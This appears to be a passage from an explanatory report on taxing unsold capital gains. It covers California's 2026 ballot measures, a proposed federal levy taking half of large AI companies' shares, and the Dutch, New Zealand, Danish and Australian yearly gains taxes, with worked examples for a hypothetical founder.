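Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the health care workers' union behind the measure had offered in June to cut the rate to 2%, but Governor Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed.

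On the same ballot, voters narrowly approved Proposition 42. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires put it there to counter the tax. Its text, in GrowSF's *The Retirement and Personal Savings Protection Act of 2026*, bans new state taxes on owning or controlling personal property, including shares and private businesses. It also bars most retroactive taxes, such as one based on where people lived before the tax took effect.

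Only another public vote can undo the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would now also have to overturn Proposition 42. California can still raise its tax on capital gains when people sell. It is less clear whether the state could tax a year's unsold gains, because such a tax would apply to income as economists define it, but people would owe it only because they owned something that had risen in value. The ban doesn't limit Congress, so it doesn't affect the federal proposals.

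In the same election, voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, but a tax like that would not apply to the founder's unsold gains.

### Paying with half the company

In July 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would collect a tax in shares on a far larger scale. According to Wamhoff and colleagues, the largest AI companies would make a one-time transfer of 50% of their stock to a public investment fund with an independent board. The fund would start at around $7 trillion and pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $1,000 for every American in the first year.

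Companies would pay this tax by issuing new shares to the fund until it owned half of each company, so the government would not need to value any company and nobody would have to find cash. If the bill covered the founder's company, her stake would fall from 20% to 10%, and its value would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. She would lose more than twice as much as under a 23.8% tax on her gain.

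But the bill would treat newly invested money the same as gains. An investor who bought shares at full price last week would lose half of them, as would the founder or a pension fund. The bill is therefore a poor substitute for a capital gains tax, though it would reach owners who never sell and are exempt from other taxes.

The public would also take on the risk that AI shares fall. A 75% fall would shrink the fund to $1.75 trillion and the yearly payment to about $250 a person. AI companies may reinvest most of their profits and pay few dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise much of the $350 billion needed for the first year's payments. Those sales could push prices down and would gradually reduce the fund's stake.

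Founders would lose much of their control. This is part of the purpose for supporters, who want the public to have a say in how AI companies operate. Congress has never used a tax to take part ownership of a company.

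## What other countries' taxes on unsold gains show

California's tax never took effect, so most of the evidence on taxing unsold assets comes from other countries. Most rich countries tax capital gains only at sale, usually at lower rates than other income or with exemptions, according to Hourani and Perret's *Taxing capital gains* (2025), published by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Denmark and New Zealand tax some unsold investments every year. The Netherlands taxes an assumed return on savings. The Netherlands and Australia both planned to tax actual unsold gains but changed course.

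Hourani and Perret consider the evidence mixed on whether lower tax rates on gains encourage investment and new companies. They report that in the United States, the highest-income 10% of households have about 70% of all unrealized gains, and the 400 wealthiest people have about 10%. In Norway, leaving aside changes in asset prices, people from the 20th percentile of wealth to the very top save a similar share of their income. If rising prices count as saving, the saving rate climbs steeply with wealth. Rich Norwegians differ from other people mainly because they keep assets that have risen in value.

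The table compares the main rules, including an Australian plan that the government dropped and a Dutch one that parliament is replacing. Under all of them, owners owe the tax every year, even if they haven't sold anything.

| Rule | Who pays | What it leaves out | How the law measures the gain | Losses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, assumed return | People with more than €59,357 in savings and investments | Main homes, stakes of 5% or more in a company | A set percentage of value on January 1 | Tax can fall to zero, but no loss carries over | In force |
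| Netherlands, actual return | Most people with savings and investments | As above, plus gains on other property and start-up shares until sale | Income plus the year's change in value | Carry forward | Parliament is replacing most of it |
| New Zealand, foreign shares | People who paid more than NZ$50,000 for them | New Zealand shares, most listed Australian shares | 5% of value on April 1 | Tax can fall to zero, but no loss carries over | In force |
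| Denmark, share savings accounts and many funds | Anyone who holds them | Shares owned directly | Income plus the year's change in value | Carry forward | In force |
| Australia, first plan for pension accounts | People with more than A$3 million in them | Everything outside the accounts | The year's change in the balance | Carry forward | Dropped in 2025 |

### Taxing an assumed return

Since 2001 the Netherlands has taxed household savings and investments on the return the law assumes they earn. This income is reported in box 3 of the tax return. According to a Dutch parliamentary record, a minister told a committee in February 2026 that the method was meant to be temporary, until the country could tax actual returns and count gains when assets are sold.

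At first the assumed return was 4% and the tax took 30% of it, so people paid 1.2% of their taxable wealth each year. The method is easy to run because the tax authority needs only the value of each asset on January 1, not what the owner paid or what she sold.

From 2017 the law assumed that richer people held more of their money in investments. It treated everything above about €1 million as invested and earning 5.39% a year. Someone who kept €100,000 of that money in a savings account owed about €1,617 in tax on it, although the account probably paid less than €300 in interest.

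In December 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the system violated European human rights law. As Gore-Langton (2026) explains in *The box 3 tax changes*, investors owed tax even in years when markets fell, and savers owed tax on returns they had chosen not to pursue. Parliament then set separate assumed returns for savings and for other assets. In June 2024 the court ruled that these rules were still unlawful for anyone who had earned less than the assumed return. The court counts unsold gains as part of the actual return and does not let owners deduct their costs, according to a government memorandum published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house.

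In 2026 the assumed return on shares is 6% and the tax rate is 36%. A shareholder therefore pays 2.16% of the value of her taxable shares, or less if she can prove that her return was below 6%.

New Zealand has used a similar method for foreign shares since 2007. It generally does not tax gains on New Zealand shares that people hold as investments. An investor with foreign shares worth NZ$100,000 on April 1 reports NZ$5,000 of income, which covers both dividends and gains, and pays NZ$1,950 at the top rate of 39%. In a bad year, individuals can report their actual return on all their foreign shares instead. They owe nothing if the total is negative, but can't use the loss in a later year. Most investment funds don't have this choice, so they pay even when their shares fall.

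### Assumed returns in a boom and a crash

Suppose the United States taxed the founder each year at 23.8% on an assumed return of 5%, with no exception for bad years. Her shares are worth $1 billion on January 1, and she has already paid tax on her gain up to that date.

| Change in her shares that year | Her gain or loss | Tax on an assumed 5% | Tax on the actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 15% | $150 million | $11.9 million | $35.7 million |
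| Up 5% | $50 million | $11.9 million | $11.9 million |
| No change | None | $11.9 million | None |
| Down 40% | −$400 million | $11.9 million | A refund or credit of up to $95.2 million |

In effect, this is a wealth tax of 1.19%. It takes 24% of a 5% gain but 8% of a 15% gain. If she sold shares each year to pay it and the rest grew by 15% a year, she would have $3.65 billion after ten years, compared with $2.95 billion under a yearly tax on her actual gains.

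Korinek and Lockwood would exempt the normal return and tax rents heavily. An assumed-return tax does nearly the reverse, because it taxes the normal return at the full rate and exempts anything the owner earns above the assumed rate.

Letting people report a lower actual return, as the Netherlands and New Zealand now do, removes the tax in a crash but makes the rule one-sided. Suppose a Dutch investor's shares rise by 25% one year and fall by 20% the next, returning to their original value. She pays 2.16% of their value for the first year and gets nothing back for the second. Someone whose shares rise by 15% every year pays the same 2.16% each year.

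A government could raise the assumed return during a boom. The Dutch cabinet tried to raise it from 6% to 7.78% for 2026, but parliament refused. Even at 7.78%, about half of a 15% gain would go untaxed.

A tax on assumed returns has one clear advantage over a tax at sale, because selling doesn't change the bill and so there is no lock-in. A wealth tax can also reduce lock-in in a country that taxes gains at sale. Schjelderup and Zoutman (2025), in *Wealth Taxation*, show in a two-period model that a wealth tax can even eliminate the incentive to postpone sales, because the owner pays it on the money she keeps by delaying the capital gains tax.

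High returns make it harder for a wealth tax to cancel the benefit of waiting to sell. Over a single year, the tax does so only if its rate equals the after-tax return on the shares. The founder's after-tax return is 3.8% when her shares grow by 5% and 11.4% when they grow by 15%. A tax of 1.19% would cancel almost a third of the benefit in the first case and about a tenth in the second.

Norway does the opposite and exempts an assumed return. When a Norwegian sells shares, Norway subtracts a safe rate of return on the purchase price from his gain and taxes the rest. If that rate were 3%, an investor who paid $100 and sold for $500 after ten years would owe nothing on about $34 of his gain and the full rate on the other $366. The founder's exemption would be close to zero because she paid almost nothing for her shares. Norway's approach comes much closer to a tax on rents, though she can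 still defer the tax for as long as she keeps her shares.

### The Dutch plan to tax actual returns

On February 12, 2026, the Dutch lower house passed a bill to tax actual returns from 2028, with all three governing parties in favor, according to a Senate voting record (Eerste Kamer, 2026). The bill would count interest, dividends and each year's change in value as income and tax them at 36%. Owners of real estate and shares in start-ups would pay tax on the gain only when they sell, since they might not have the cash to pay it earlier.

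The bill let people use losses only against later income. Ignoring a small exemption, an investor whose shares go from €100 to €1,000 and then to €200, as in the earlier example, would owe €324 for the first year. That is more than his shares are worth at the end of the second year. He could carry forward the €800 loss but would get no refund. Weak relief for losses was one reason legislators gave for voting no, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (2026).

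The governing parties' senators were less willing to tax unsold gains than their colleagues in the lower house. They objected to the idea in a debate on June 30, according to the tax firm Meijburg's *Stand van zaken nieuwe box 3-stelsel na plenaire behandeling* (2026). One senator called a yearly tax in this form an international novelty, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (2026). That is roughly true of a tax on most of the shares private investors own, though Denmark has taxed many funds this way for years. The Senate postponed its vote amid speculation that two of the three governing parties would vote against the bill, according to Darroch's *Setback for asset tax plan as BBB threatens to force Senate vote* (2026).

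The government then gave way. It proposed an amending bill under which people would pay tax on gains from shares, bonds and funds only when they sell, emigrate or die. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Box 3 na de stemming* (2026), an article on a partisan news site, gives the main terms:

- The new system starts on January 1, 2029, and gains from before that date stay untaxed.
- About 90% of the wealth that fluctuates in price moves to taxation at sale.
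- Interest and dividends remain taxable every year.
- Losses carry forward without a time limit.
- A small remainder, including cryptocurrency in the owner's own digital wallet, faces the yearly tax in 2029 and probably moves to taxation at sale in 2030.

The lower house passed the amending bill on November 12 with the support of three right-wing opposition parties, whose votes could also give it a majority in the Senate, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026). The same evening, the house voted to cut the standard rate to 35.5% and tax yearly returns above €60,000 at a higher rate, according to Hart van Nederland's *Meerderheid Tweede Kamer stemt in met belastingplan, inclusief miljonairstaks* (2026). De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that the higher rate will be 38.5%.

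None of this is law yet. The Senate plans to debate the amending bill on December 14 and 15 if the government answers its written questions in time, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026).

The Dutch finance ministry estimates that letting people delay paying tax on gains until they sell will cost about €15 billion in revenue up to 2035, as Gore-Langton reports. Much of that tax should arrive later, because the bill treats death as a sale. An American law that allowed the same delay but kept the step-up in basis at death would permanently lose a larger share of the delayed tax.

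### Yearly taxation in Denmark

Denmark taxes unsold gains every year in products that banks and fund managers run. Since 2019 Danes have been able to put money into a share savings account, up to a limit that was 166,200 kroner (about $25,000) in 2025. The tax is 17% of the year's whole return, including unsold gains. The bank calculates the tax and takes it from the account early the next year. A loss in one year reduces the tax on later gains in the account.

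Outside these accounts, investors pay tax each year on unsold gains in many funds that reinvest their profits, including most foreign index funds. For approved share funds, the 2025 rate is 27% on share income up to 67,500 kroner (about $10,000) and 42% above that. If the fund falls in value, investors can generally set the loss against other gains and dividends from listed shares, in that year or later, but they don't get a cash refund.

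Danes who own company shares directly pay the same rates as investors in funds taxed yearly, but only when they sell. Someone who pays the 42% rate and holds a single share for thirty years has an effective annual tax rate of 27% if the share grows by 5% a year and 14% if it grows by 15%. In a fund taxed yearly, the rate is 42% in both cases. An AI boom would therefore make it more attractive to pick individual shares, which are riskier than a diversified fund.

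Danish pension providers pay 15.3% each year on their customers' returns, including unsold gains. They carry losses forward, so revenue swings with the markets. It fell sharply in 2022, when shares and bonds both lost value. Pension funds also own stakes in private companies and have to value them every year for their accounts, so they can use the same values for tax.

### Australia's pension accounts

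Australians save for retirement in superannuation accounts, where earnings are normally taxed at 15%. In 2023 the government proposed another 15% tax on earnings from the part of a person's balance above A$3 million. To keep the calculation simple, it defined earnings as the change in the balance over the year, adjusted for deposits and withdrawals.

Suppose a saver's balance grew from A$4 million to A$5 million because her investments rose in value. Two fifths of the final balance is above the A$3 million threshold, so two fifths of her A$1 million gain, or A$400,000, would be taxed at 15%. She would owe A$60,000 even if the fund had sold nothing. She could pay it herself or take the money out of the account. If the balance later fell, she could set the loss against future earnings but would get no refund. The government expected the tax to raise about A$2.3 billion in its first full year.

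Critics objected that some people who hold a farm, business premises or start-up shares in a self-managed pension fund might not have the cash to pay. They also objected that the threshold would not rise with inflation, so it would gradually catch more savers. The Daily Perspective's *Division 296* (2026) attributes the government's retreat to a backlash from Paul Keating, a former Labor prime minister, and puts the share of account holders affected at under 0.5%.

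Australia's Labor government canceled the tax on unrealized gains, indexed the threshold and delayed the start by a year, according to Professional Planner's *Labor retreats on Div 296 reform, rejects suggestions of policy misstep*. The law that parliament passed in 2026 covers dividends, interest, rent and realized gains. According to AusTax Tools' *Division 296 Start Date*, the total tax is 30% on earnings from the part of a superannuation balance between A$3 million and A$10 million, and 40% on earnings from the part above A$10 million.

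Australia then raised its tax on realized gains. Until now, individuals who have held an asset for at least a year have paid tax on only half of the gain. A new law replaces this discount with an inflation adjustment and a minimum tax of 30% for gains that arise from July 1, 2027 (KPMG, 2026). The law received royal assent on June 26, 2026, according to Orbitax's *Australia Enacts New Capital Gains Tax Rules*.

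An Australian founder who starts a company after that date will have almost no purchase price to adjust for inflation. If she pays the top income tax rate of 47%, the rate on her gain would double from 23.5% to 47%, unless some special relief applied. She would still owe nothing until she sold, so the higher rate would give her more reason not to sell.

### Administration and politics

The Dutch and Australian yearly taxes failed mainly for lack of political support. In Australia, people who run their own pension funds already had to value the assets every year, and the original plan would have used balances that all funds already reported. The Dutch plan would have been expensive, requiring about 900 extra tax staff. But according to the Eerste Kamer's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3* (2026), the banks' association told senators at a hearing that banks had already done much of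 the technical work when the government changed course.

The Dutch tax authority objected most firmly to the switch to taxing gains when assets are sold. It considered the amending bill unworkable for 2028, according to *Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), an opinion by the Raad van State, which reviews Dutch bills. Running the two systems side by side would have required 252 staff and about €31 million in additional costs. Until 2030, the authority would also have lacked some of the outside information it needs to check tax returns.

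A yearly tax on a listed share requires only the price at each year's end and a record of any trades or dividends in between. A tax at sale requires the purchase price. If an investor buys the same share several times, the Dutch bill requires an average cost, which must be kept up to date.

The Raad van State advised the government to move to a new system in one step in 2030, but the lower house chose 2029. The head of the tax authority's box 3 program told senators that 2029 was realistic if the government first resolved the problems that banks and tax advisers had raised. The banks asked the government not to make them build systems for 2029 that they would have to change in 2030.

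Administrative limits did contribute to the political failure in one respect. Letting people carry losses back to the previous year would have answered a serious objection to the yearly tax. The government was still studying the idea in March, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (2026). But adding a carryback would have used all the time the tax authority had in 2029 for changing its income tax computer systems, which would have delayed later reforms.

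The assumed-return system failed for a different reason. It was cheap to run and lasted two decades, but it taxed people without regard to their actual returns, and the Dutch courts rejected this when those returns were lower than assumed.

### What this means for founders

None of these yearly taxes would cover most of the founder's fortune. In the Netherlands, anyone who owns at least 5% of a company pays tax on that stake in box 2, a separate part of the tax return. With her 20% stake, she would owe up to 31% on dividends and on her gain when she sold. She would owe about $310 million if she sold today, but no tax on the gain while she kept the shares. Box 2 shares are mostly business capital that is hard to sell, while box 3 shares are mostly in portfolios that are easy to sell, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg* (2025).

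A Danish founder who owned her shares directly would also pay tax only when she sold them. A New Zealand founder would usually pay nothing on the gain from her own company. The Australian plan would have affected a founder only if she held shares in her pension account.

These countries therefore provide almost no evidence about valuing a founder's private company every year, or about how the founder would respond to the tax. Governments that have considered private shares have tended to make exceptions for them. The Dutch yearly tax exempted start-up shares until they were sold. In 2025 New Zealand's government proposed letting recent migrants pay tax on certain unlisted foreign shares only when they sold them, with 30% of the gain exempt. It wanted to stop taxing newcomers, including people with start-up shares, on wealth they couldn't easily turn into cash.

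Danish pension funds provide modest evidence that large investors can value private stakes for tax each year. But unlike a founder, a fund has professional staff, many other assets to pay from and no company to keep control of. The Danish evidence applies better to a founder whose company is listed, because her shares have a public price, like those in a Danish savings account. Unlike ordinary savers, though, she would still have to sell part of a controlling stake to pay the tax.

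Switching from taxing gains every year to taxing them at sale also benefits founders more than ordinary investors. Hourani and Perret cite Canadian data showing that people usually sell business property all at once after owning it for a long time, while most people with portfolio gains report them in several different years. Under a tax at sale, ordinary investors therefore typically pay gradually, while founders may pay nothing on the gains in their stakes for decades.

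The Netherlands limits one way that owners can live off their shares without selling them. If an owner borrows more than €500,000 from her own company, the excess counts as box 2 income. De Dagelijkse Standaard reports that this limit will fall by €80,000 a year from 2027 until it reaches €100,000 in 2031, to help pay for delaying the new box 3 system. If SpaceX were Dutch, the rule would cover a loan like the one it made to Musk, but the rule doesn't cover an ordinary bank loan secured by listed shares.
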